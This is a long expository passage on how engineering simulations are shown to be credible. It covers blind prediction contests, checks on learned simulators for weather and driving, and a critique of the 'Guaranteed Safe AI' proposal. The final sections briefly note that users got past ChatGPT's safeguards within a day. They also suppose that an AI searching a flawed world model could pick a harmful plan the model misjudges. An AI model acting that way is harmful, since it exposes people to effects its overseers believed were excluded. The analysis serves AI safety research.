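Barbedienne and colleagues also object that existing schemes rely largely on what modellers report about their own work. This is a particular problem with suppliers, who often deliver submodels in compiled form to protect their know-how, so the buyer can't easily check their claims. An earlier scheme from IRT SystemX, the French research institute that led the 2026 paper, sets a minimum score in each of five areas, depending partly on whether the model will become part of a larger simulation. This is sensible, but it doesn't measure how the models' errors combine.

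None of the methods Barbedienne and colleagues reviewed can rank whole submodels by their effect on the final result. Sobol indices rank individual inputs. Researchers who study neural networks remove neurons to find out which ones matter, but removing a submodel leaves the next one without its inputs. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing each submodel with a simpler or deliberately worse version and measuring how much the final result changes. This is still only a proposal, but it would help engineers decide which submodel to test most thoroughly. They would still need measurements of the assembled system to check the accuracy of the whole simulation, and these are often unavailable early in a design.

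### A conversation or a certificate

Sandia responds to much of this criticism by saying that the scores are meant to start a conversation. Hills and colleagues write that the goal was never really to grade simulations, and they dropped the word "maturity" from the names of the levels because users took it as a grade. They also reject an unwritten rule that simulations for nuclear weapons must reach level 2, since results with lower scores are often useful. Swiler and Knupp, in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)*, likewise describe the PCMM as a communication tool that must come with a discussion of the evidence.

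Some evidence supports this view. The aerodynamics team, which was studying the B61 bomb while carried by an aircraft, found a gap in its validation experiments and reported better communication among its members. But the discussion rarely extended beyond the team. Earlier assessments had changed a programme's plans or improved communication with customers in only a few areas, and some analysts thought the exercise was a waste of time because their customers already trusted them.

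The reply does not work for the industrial levels, because companies use them to decide whether to skip a test. At ZF, the simulation engineer assesses the model, and a board of test, simulation and product experts checks the assessment. Once the board approves it, managers can use the model instead of a physical test to show that a product meets a requirement. The level then works as a certificate, and if it is wrong, the company has skipped the test that might have revealed the mistake.

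ZF's board is a better safeguard than letting a team score itself. The board could also give managers the estimated error along with the level. At level 4, ZF already requires engineers to quantify the output's uncertainty, so the figure should be available.

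## How accurate blind predictions have been

Blind contests give more direct evidence of accuracy than scoring schemes, which mostly record how carefully engineers worked. The organisers describe an experiment, collect predictions from many teams, and only then reveal the measurements.

Blind prediction is a harder test than most validation studies, because analysts can't tune a simulation to a result they haven't seen. A blind prediction contest also shows how much the answer depends on the analyst, because all the teams start from the same information.

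### A wind turbine in steady air

In 2000, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested a turbine with a 10-metre rotor in a NASA wind tunnel large enough for full-size aircraft. NREL (2000) issued rules that September that separated the blind predictions from a later round with calibrated models. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001) report in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* that 30 experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools.

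The easiest case was a wind of 7 metres per second blowing straight at the rotor, slow enough for the air to follow the blades smoothly. Even so, the predicted power ranged from 25 to 175 percent of the measured value, and the predicted bending force on the blades from 85 to 150 percent. At 20 metres per second, most of each blade was stalled, meaning the air had separated from its surface, and the predicted power ranged from 30 to 250 percent of the measured value. The measurements were often close to the average of the predictions, so faulty measurements are unlikely to explain the discrepancies.

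Some predictions of total power or bending were correct only because errors on the inner and outer parts of the blade cancelled. The best entry, a detailed simulation of the airflow, predicted the forces along the blade well even in deep stall. But it needed days of computing for each case and could not handle wind from an angle. Its modeller had also got poor results with some other airfoils.

### Flow in medical devices

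The FDA has run two contests on simulating blood flow. In one, 28 groups predicted the flow through a nozzle that narrows from 12 millimetres to 4 and then suddenly widens. Many did well at the lowest of five flow rates, where the flow was smooth throughout. At one of the higher rates, only two matched the measured speed along the centre line. A common mistake was to apply a turbulence model to the whole nozzle, although the flow in the inlet and the throat was still smooth.

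The other contest used a small centrifugal blood pump running at six combinations of speed and flow rate. Ponnaluri, Hariharan and colleagues (2022), in *Results of the Interlaboratory Computational Fluid Dynamics Study*, compared 24 entries with the measurements:

| Quantity | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure rise across the pump | Within two standard deviations of the average measurement in all six conditions | 10 of 24 entries |
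| Speed of the flow | Within 20% in three regions, in three of the conditions | None of the nine entries that met the pressure criterion and had usable speed data |
| Red blood cells destroyed | Within one standard deviation | 14 of 36 predictions, from six teams |
| The same damage relative to one reference condition | Within one standard deviation | 20 of 25 predictions, from five teams |

Many of the wrong predictions of absolute damage were off by a factor of ten or more. The relative predictions were better, probably because errors common to both conditions cancelled, as they can when an engineer compares two similar bone plates.

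One team made six of the 14 correct predictions of absolute damage, one for each condition. It also overestimated the pressure in all six conditions and was often wrong about the flow. Ponnaluri and colleagues suspect that the team happened to choose good coefficients for its purely empirical damage formula.

### Tearing metal apart

Sandia has run three Fracture Challenges, in which teams predict how an unfamiliar metal part will tear. In the 2012 challenge, thirteen teams received test data on a steel and a drawing of a plate with a notch and three holes. Nearly all correctly predicted the force at which the first crack would appear, but only a few correctly predicted how far the notch would have opened by then. The force was easier to predict because it hardly changed as the plate approached cracking, so a team could be wrong about when the crack started and still get the force right.

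The organisers were also surprised that, of 16 plates cut from the same sheet, 12 cracked along one path and four along another. The path seemed to depend on differences of a few percent in the spacing between the notch and the holes, and many of the plates were slightly outside the machining tolerance of 0.05 millimetres. No team had varied the dimensions in its blind predictions.

In 2014, fourteen teams predicted how a titanium plate would tear at two speeds, one a thousand times faster than the other. Ten predicted the crack path correctly at both speeds. Half of the teams predicted the force to within 10 percent of the measured range up to its peak. Most of the others predicted too much force, often because their models did not let the plate turn freely on the pins that pulled it.

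The third challenge used 3D-printed stainless steel, and all 21 teams predicted the right crack path. When the part had stretched by 0.25 millimetres, 19 of the teams were within 10 percent of the measured force. At 1 millimetre the metal was tearing, and the predicted forces ranged from almost zero to about 9 kilonewtons, compared with a measured force of 6.5 kilonewtons.

Predictions therefore improved from one challenge to the next. But the material and shape changed each time, and after 2012 the organisers supplied more useful calibration tests, so better models may account for only part of the improvement.

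### How often the stated range was right

In the fracture challenges, teams were also asked how uncertain their predictions were. In 2014, the teams made 84 predictions of force up to the peak and gave an uncertainty range for 69 of them. At most 33 of those ranges overlapped the measured range.

Other ranges were too wide to be useful. One team's best estimate of a force was 20,202 newtons, close to the 20,230 to 20,650 that the laboratories measured, but the team gave a range of 10,058 to 24,983. An engineer who designed for the lower limit would make the part about twice as strong as necessary.

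In the third challenge, ten teams each predicted the 20th and 80th percentiles of the force at four displacements, giving 40 ranges. A range that correctly described the variation between specimens should almost always have contained the middle measured value. Only 10 of the 40 did, although three more missed by less than 0.1 percent. The central predictions were better than in 2014, but there is little sign that the teams had become better at judging their own errors.

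More advanced statistics did not guarantee a better range. One team inferred its material parameters with Bayesian methods, but none of its four ranges contained the measured result. Its best estimate was already 11 percent too high at the smallest displacement, so the main error probably came from something other than the parameters it varied. The nuclear teams in PREMIUM had similar trouble with their uncertainty bands.

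### What is easy to predict

The contests suggest that engineers predict smooth flow and the early deformation of metal much better than separated flow, turbulence, fracture or damage to blood. *FDA Benchmark Medical Device Flow Models for CFD Validation* (2017) reports that errors in flow speed were most common where the flow separated. In one condition of the pump test, eight of the entries that were accurate on pressure had errors of 7 to 14 percent in part of the rotor and 16 to 28 percent in the outlet, where the channel widens.

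The likely reason is that the easier cases depend mostly on well-established equations and a few properties that laboratories can measure, while the harder ones need empirical formulas calibrated under other conditions. Fracture also happens after the metal stretches and thins, so a team has to predict both correctly before it can predict the tear.

Analysts sometimes made poor predictions even when the physics was familiar. Their predictions of turbine power at 7 metres per second varied widely although the flow was smooth, and the errors from the loading pins in 2014 concerned the simplest part of the problem. Familiar physics helps only if the analyst also gets the inputs and boundary conditions right. On harder problems, one model still predicted the stalled turbine blade well, and every team found the crack path in the 3D-printed part.

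### Same information, different answers

Analysts who choose the same kind of model can still get very different results. In the pump contest, 13 entries used the same turbulence model, but six met the pressure criterion and seven did not. Mesh sizes ranged from about half a million to 76 million cells, but this did not explain the differences either. Because the entries differed in many other ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of refining a mesh.

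Two teams in the third fracture challenge used the same type of plasticity model and fracture criterion, and calibrated them to the same kinds of test. At a displacement of 1 millimetre, one team predicted a force of 1.4 kilonewtons and the other predicted 5.8. The less accurate team used simpler elements that were almost four times as large, which may explain much of the difference.

NREL gave the wind-turbine modellers results from several wind-tunnel tests of the blade's cross-section, and each modeller had to judge which results to use and how to adjust them for a rotating blade. The participants thought these decisions probably caused most of the disagreement at low wind speed. NREL deliberately left the decisions to the modellers because designers face them too.

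Some errors were much simpler. In 2014, one team reported the force at a single point of its mesh instead of adding up the forces at all the points on the boundary. Ponnaluri and colleagues had to leave out several results that looked like reporting mistakes.

Using a second, independent team is a good way to catch errors like these. Averaging several teams' predictions also helps, but it reduces only the errors that differ between teams. In the third fracture challenge, most teams predicted that the metal would fail earlier than it did, and the median prediction at 1 millimetre was about a third too low.

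### Are contests a fair test?

Contest entries may be less careful than the simulations used to certify aircraft or medical devices. Many participants were unpaid volunteers, and some probably ran out of time before they could estimate their uncertainty. The fracture contest organisers also looked for shapes whose failure nobody could guess, whereas a manufacturer often has test results for a similar part. A certification team would normally have reviewers to catch a wrongly reported force.

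Some evidence suggests that careful work makes blind predictions more accurate. In *Sandia Fracture Challenge 3*, Karlson, Alleman and colleagues (2019) describe a team from Sandia itself that combined rigorous calibration with several statistical assessments of uncertainty. The team was one of only two whose predictions stayed within the experimental scatter at all four displacements.

Carelessness explains only part of the errors in blind predictions. The wind-turbine modellers were specialists, and they had much more information than the designer of a new turbine would have. The air in the tunnel was also far steadier than real wind. Errors in a blind contest are probably larger than those of a well-reviewed simulation that stays close to its calibration data, but they may be similar to, or even smaller than, the errors in the first prediction of a new design.

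The opposite objection is that published validation studies make simulations look better than they are, because a team whose model failed has little reason to write about it. NREL kept its entries anonymous to spare the participants embarrassment, which suggests how unwelcome such results are. If the ten entries with the right pressures in the pump contest had been the only ones published, each as a journal article, a reader would have seen ten successes and no failures. The team that predicted blood damage correctly could have published a seemingly perfect validation by leaving out its pressure and flow predictions.

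Contests avoid most of this bias by reporting every entry. An OECD nuclear benchmark in 2012 let teams improve their solutions after seeing the measurements, but did not let them withdraw the originals. Teams can still skip the questions they expect to get wrong, and only eight of the 24 pump entries included predictions of blood damage.

These contests were also all held before 2020, and none measures how accurate a particular company's predictions are for its own products. A company could find out by filing every prediction before the test and keeping the wrong ones on record.

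## Checking simulators learned from data

The simulations in these contests all solved equations that people had written. A neural network can instead learn to predict a system's behaviour from recordings. Its developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output matches the recorded examples. Such networks already forecast the weather and generate video of traffic for testing self-driving cars.

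A learned simulator usually predicts one short step, then uses that output to predict the next. A five-day weather forecast in six-hour steps takes 20 of them. If each step adds an error of 1 percent, the total is 20 percent. If each step also enlarges the existing error by a tenth, the total is 57 percent. Conventional simulations accumulate errors too, but their equations don't depend on which situations someone recorded. A learned simulator can drift into states unlike any in its training data, and it then has to predict the next step from them.

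### What is left to verify

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts the established practices to learned models and makes 16 recommendations. The order-of-accuracy test is hard to apply to these models. For a conventional program, the test checks that the error shrinks on finer grids at the rate theory predicts. Theory gives no such rate for most neural networks, and there is no general procedure for enlarging a network as the data grow.

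Engineers can still measure how the error falls as the training data grows. Suppose a network's error on fresh test cases is 8 percent after training on 1000 examples, 4 percent after 4000 and 3.7 percent after 16,000. The first drop fits the usual rule for random sampling, in which four times the data halves the error. The second drop is much smaller, and the cause could be a programming mistake, noisy data, a network that is too small or training that stopped at a poor fit. Jakeman and colleagues recommend reporting such tests anyway. They also advise repeating the training with different data samples and random starting values to see how much the error varies.

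They also suggest a counterpart to manufactured solutions. The tester generates artificial data from a network with random parameters, trains a second network on those data and compares the two networks. Because the tester knows the right answer, a large error points to a problem in the code or the training.

For solution verification, most teams only measure the error on data they held back from training. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient because it does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger network. Engineers can at least compare a surrogate network with the slower simulation it approximates, but when a network is trained on recordings, only the recordings define what it should compute. Engineers therefore have to use validation to check much of what verification would otherwise cover.

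### Validation and the training data

Validation carries over more easily, because comparing predictions with measurements doesn't require equations. The developers must not have used those measurements for training or calibration. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with a network that replaces a simulation of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland and is intended to predict the glacier's ice loss by 2100. The developers train the network on simulation results, then calibrate the friction under the ice until the network reproduces measured surface speeds. They validate it by checking whether it predicts how fast the line where the ice begins to float has moved in recent years.

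Machine-learning specialists also use "validation" to mean testing on held-out data that resemble the training data. A good score on such a test gives little information about the glacier in 2100.

NASA added advice on AI models to the handbook it approved in February 2026. The advice applies mainly to models that predict how a real system will respond, and less to tools such as chatbots. A team should explain where the training data came from, what it assumed about them and how it built the model, then test the model on independent data. NASA considers the choice and preparation of data perhaps the most important evidence, and suggests showing that:

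- there are enough data to fit every parameter as confidently as the application requires
- the data include off-nominal conditions, such as faults, as well as normal ones
- the team has looked for coincidental patterns
- the data are not so clean that the model can't handle noisy real inputs

Off-nominal data matter most for safety and are often the hardest to get, because recordings of normal operation contain few failures. The first item is hard to satisfy literally because large networks can have more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter values fit the data equally well. The machine with friction showed the same problem on a small scale. It would be more useful to show confidence in the predictions than in each parameter.

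NASA also warns that users may be unable to examine the training data. Even "open" models often come with their learned parameters but not their training data, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible. Users then can't be sure that a test is independent, because the model may have been trained on the same cases. Testing the model against measurements made after training ended avoids this problem.

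### What the uncertainty estimate leaves out

Learned models add two sources of uncertainty to the usual ones. Sampling error arises because the training data are finite and noisy. Optimization error arises because training can settle on different solutions from different random starts. Some methods estimate the uncertainty of every prediction, but Jakeman and colleagues caution that accounting for a single source is usually not enough.

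Training several networks and comparing their predictions reveals some of this uncertainty, but it may not reveal a gap in the data that all the networks share. For models that combine trusted equations with a less reliable component, engineers can use methods like the one Oliver and colleagues applied to the mass on a spring. Jakeman and colleagues conclude that estimating the error due to the form of a purely learned model still needs significant research.

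### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out different storms, then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and Category 5 in these data corresponds to less than about 970 hectopascals.

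| What the training data left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressures below 988 hPa | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Such data from one ocean basin only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the first two versions predicted a pressure below 970 hectopascals. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days. This mistake appeared in all 255 of its forecasts, which came from five separately trained networks and 51 starting conditions, so agreement between the networks was not evidence that they were right.

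The average scores did not reveal the problem either, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. Checking the range of pressures would not have helped, because the restricted training data included many pressures below 988 hectopascals in storms outside the tropics, which get their energy in a different way from tropical cyclones. The result for single basins suggests that the network could apply what it had learned in one place to another with similar physics.

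That result covers one model and one kind of extreme, and newer models do better on some extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. A model called FGN forecast location better than the ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones trained it on a cyclone database as well as general weather data, and report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

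Studies of record-breaking weather disagree. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found physics-based models better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found AI models better at predicting record heat in every region they examined. They attribute many of the earlier results to comparing single forecasts that aim at different quantities. For example, a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. Using a range of forecasts avoids this bias towards milder weather.

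These results are consistent with the experiment with the missing storms, because a record temperature in one place may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data. A closer counterexample is StormGen, which generates artificial rainstorms. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), it produced storms beyond the limits of its training data, in the range of real storms that the researchers had withheld. Generating plausible extreme storms is a different task from predicting that a particular storm will become extreme, but the result shows that learned models can sometimes go beyond the range of their training data.

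### Testing a driving policy in a learned world

A world model predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Developers of self-driving cars can connect one to a driving policy, the program that chooses the car's actions, and count how often the policy crashes in the generated traffic. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) object that this uses one untested product to judge another. They propose what a world model must be shown to do before such a test counts as evidence.

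Their main concern is the action-coverage gap. A world model learns the probability p(o′ | o, a) of the next observation o′, given the current observation o and the action a. It learns this from recordings that mostly come from human drivers, so its estimate is reliable only for actions those drivers took in similar situations. Suppose the drivers change lanes only when there is room. The world model may learn that changing lanes is always followed by a clear road. A reckless policy that pulls into occupied lanes would then look safe, because the other cars in the simulation would disappear or make way.

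Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels. A world model can reach a level only if it has met the requirements of the ones below.

| Level | What the developers must show | What a test result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | Nothing yet, because the reactions may be wrong |
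| L2 | Reactions are valid within a declared range of conditions and length of time, and the simulator refuses inputs outside that range | Valid within the range |
| L3 | Engineers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure | Still valid only within the range, but failures outside it are visible |
| L4 | Success in the simulator predicts success in reality, within the range | Counts as safety evidence |

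They tried the lower levels on two models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each model received a commanded path for 400 short clips, and a separate network estimated the car's motion from the generated video.

| Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video quality score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
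| Clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time before the average distance exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced better images than Epona but followed actions less well, so a developer who chose by video quality would have picked the worse simulator for this purpose. Even this one case shows that good images do not guarantee correct reactions. The comparison does not explain why the ranking reversed, because the two models differ in design, training data and size, and the researchers generated Epona's clips but used published ones for Vista.

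Even Epona's result is poor for a safety test. A car braking hard from 50 kilometres per hour takes about two seconds to stop. That is longer than Vista's limit and within Epona's, but both models were bad at following commands to start and stop. The limits are also generous. Oefinger and colleagues chose 1.8 metres, half the width of a US lane, so that the car would stay in its lane, but they average the distance over the whole path up to that moment. This average grows roughly in proportion to time, so the distance at the end is about twice as large, or 3.4 metres for both models.

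Neither model has reached L2, since nobody compared the reactions with real dynamics or tested whether the models reject unfamiliar inputs. Oefinger and colleagues leave open whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order. They also say that no general method yet exists for defining a training range and reliably detecting inputs outside it, and that the data on real failures needed for L3 are scarce. One method they suggest for L2 is checking whether several networks disagree, but this would have given little warning about Hurricane Lee.

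L4 may also need to be stricter. It requires simulated outcomes to correlate with real ones, but a simulator that made every policy look ten times safer than it is could still rank the policies perfectly. Such a simulator would be good enough for choosing between policies, as with the tibial trays, but not for deciding whether the chosen policy is safe enough to drive.

### What the rules for automated vehicles require

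The European Union already regulates simulations used to approve fully automated vehicles. The current text of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on EUR-Lex, requires a credibility assessment that considers the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results matter. The manufacturer must document its assumptions and data, keep every version of the software it used for certification, and justify the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality. The assessment defines the conditions in which the simulation may support an approval. An amendment in force since 24 March 2026 added detailed technical requirements for approving automated valet parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for Automated Valet Parking*.

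A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles with automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a global technical regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also monitor how the vehicles perform on the road, which could eventually show whether the simulations were right. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft technical regulation relied on this kind of safety assurance rather than explicit performance figures.

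Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date about a month after publication, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by the testing-software vendor Foretellix, also gives January 2027 for UN Regulation No. 185. In September, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

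The EU's credibility requirements cover any simulation model, including learned ones, but some are hard to apply to a network like Vista. Verification, for example, means checking the simulation against its specifications, including its mathematical model, and nobody has written a mathematical model of the traffic that Vista generates. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to validate the simulation in enough scenarios that it will perform the same way in others, but the FourCastNet trained without strong storms would have passed any number of tests on ordinary weather. A manufacturer could reduce the problem by using a learned simulator only within a declared range, but would still need a reliable way to detect when a test fell outside that range.

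## World models as a basis for AI safety guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems give mathematical guarantees that the systems will behave safely. Each guarantee would hold relative to a world model, so what it establishes about the real world depends on the same kind of evidence that engineers collect for any other simulation.

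Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because tests can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even that conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without one. The car's record may also stop being a good guide to its safety if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

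### What the proof covers

Besides the world model, the proposal includes a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that others can check. The result may be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose an AI controls a water tank whose level must never rise above 5 metres. The tank has an area of 10 square metres, at most 0.5 cubic metres of water flows in each second, and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close. The level can therefore rise by at most 5 centimetres a second, or 1 metre while the valve closes. If the AI always starts closing the valve before the level passes 4 metres, the level stays within the limit. A verifier can prove this without knowing how the AI makes its decisions or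 how the inflow varies.

Now suppose someone connects a second pipe, and the inflow reaches 0.8 cubic metres a second. The level can rise by 1.6 metres, to 5.6 metres, while the valve closes. The proof is still correct, but its model no longer describes the tank.

To prevent this, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should overestimate the range of what could happen. It can leave out everything else, but the developers can only tell which effects are relevant if they already know what could cause harm, and for a tank there are only a few such things.

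### Grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it. The current version of their paper has six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic cause-and-effect models, which developers can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models written by people |
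| 3 | One or more probabilistic cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The proof holds in every possible world |

The driving simulators Vista and Epona would be at level 1. Most conventional engineering simulations would reach level 3 at best, because they contain empirical formulas that nobody has derived from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models, such as epidemic simulators, at level 4 or 5. This does not fit their definitions, since nobody has proved an epidemic simulator correct from the laws of physics.

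The levels mostly reflect how well people can understand a model and how firmly it rests on accepted theory. Unlike the L0 to L4 ladder for driving simulators, none explicitly requires comparing the model with measurements. Experts could audit every line of a model and still not know that its predictions were 40 percent too low. Even Level 4 would not be enough by itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

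### What an engineer would ask

The usual questions about a simulation are easy to answer for the tank, but much harder for an AI that advises a government on economic policy:

| Question | Water tank | Economic policy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the context of use? | Deciding whether the level can pass 5 metres | Deciding whether a policy could do serious harm, which people define differently |
| What is the validation domain? | Every inflow up to the limit | Past economies, none of which had such an adviser |
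| How large is the discrepancy? | Engineers can fill the tank many times and measure it | Nobody can rerun an economy under the same conditions |
| What evidence is there at each level of the hierarchy? | Tests of the valve, the sensor and the whole tank | Studies of individual choices and single markets, but no controlled test of the whole |

Many controlled machines resemble the tank. New technology is more like the economy, because there may be no measurements of anything similar. The most difficult case is a situation that the AI itself creates. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to produce unprecedented situations. These situations can fall outside the validation domain, where extrapolating a model's error requires some reason to expect that the error will stay small.

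An AI that uses a world model to search for the best plan can pick one that looks best only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose a model is wrong about one plan in 10,000 and makes those plans look both safe and unusually profitable. A plan picked at random is unlikely to be one of them. But if the AI compares a million plans and picks the most profitable, about 100 of the candidates will be mistakes of this kind, and it will probably pick one of them, even if it intends no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in safety specifications, but it applies to world models too.

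### A guarantee over a million steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A system that makes one decision a second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. Over that period the formula gives:

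| Chance of a model error per step | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

A 99 percent guarantee therefore requires an ε of about 10⁻⁸. Suppose developers try to establish this by testing alone and never see an error. If the error rate were ε, the chance of N independent trials without an error would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 95 percent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 percent, so

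N ≈ ln 20 / ε ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸

At one trial a second, this takes nine and a half years. If one error occurs, the total rises to about 470 million trials.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that test conditions match those in use. For example, 300 million readings from one mild summer do not test performance in a heatwave. It also assumes that the error rate stays the same after testing and that someone can recognise an error when it happens. The guarantee also assumes that the specification captures what people want and that the system in use is the one the proof describes.

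In some ways the calculation is too strict, because it treats every error in the model as a safety failure, though many are harmless. Trials are also not the only evidence. Conservation of mass, for example, is well enough established that a model can rely on it without 300 million trials. The figure matters most for parts of a world model that are supported only by statistical evidence, such as learned predictions of how people will react.

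An independent monitor can make undetected errors much rarer, but testing it on naturally occurring errors still takes many steps. If the model is wrong at one step in 10,000 and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those errors, undetected errors occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per step. By the same formula, testing each part separately takes only about 30,000 trials. But each trial of the monitor requires a model error, and 30,000 errors would take about 300 million steps to occur naturally. Engineers can create faults on purpose, but only of kinds they have thought of.

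Guarantees over shorter periods are also easier to support. For a 99 percent guarantee over 1000 steps, ε can be 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 trials to establish. But if the operators renew the guarantee 1000 times, and each period actually has a 1 percent chance of failure, the system will almost certainly fail at some point. Renewing the guarantee helps only if fresh measurements make the model more accurate each time.

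### Can caution replace accuracy?

Critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is good practice but, like the weapons laboratories' ratios, it protects only against errors that somebody has allowed for.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, gives a stronger reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), arguing that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The tank's proof works this way, because it covers every inflow up to the limit.

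Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model would contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for every one of them. But a set wide enough to be safe may rule out useful actions. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 metre from a car's path and could step out at any moment at 3 metres a second. A passing car must be able to stop within a third of a second, before the pedestrian reaches its path. If the car needs two seconds to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, it could pass at only about 8 kilometres an hour. A narrower set would let it go faster, but the guarantee would then depend on the assumption that pedestrians never behave in the ways the set excludes.

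Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only replaces one problem with another, because developers still have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. That dismissal is too sweeping, as the tank shows, but the objection is much stronger for human psychology.

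In a 2024 essay that Ammann also answers, Andrew Dickson argues more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, and that the most serious AI threats involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model precisely. Dickson also describes supporters as hoping to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach does not rely on this, since a specification can allow for some probability of harm. This reply corrects Dickson's description, but a claim that the probability is tiny also needs evidence.

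Both critics use DNA synthesis as an example. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies that the risk from a DNA sequence is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that it is enough to check whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each one with every protein on the cell's surface. That is a much smaller problem, but the check would also block some useful gene therapies. It also assumes that only interactions between single pairs of proteins matter. Dengue virus can also enter some immune cells with the help of the patient's own antibodies, which the check would miss.

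Steve Omohundro, another co-author, described a simpler plan in a comment on the same article. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine follows such a list, but the proof would not cover the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least explicit. Explicit assumptions are an advantage here, as they were for the worst-case bounds.

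Their remaining argument is less convincing. They reason that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a guarantee requires a world model that is accurate for every plan the verifier might approve, while an AI needs to predict the effects of only one plan and can correct its course along the way.

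### Does engineering credibility carry over?

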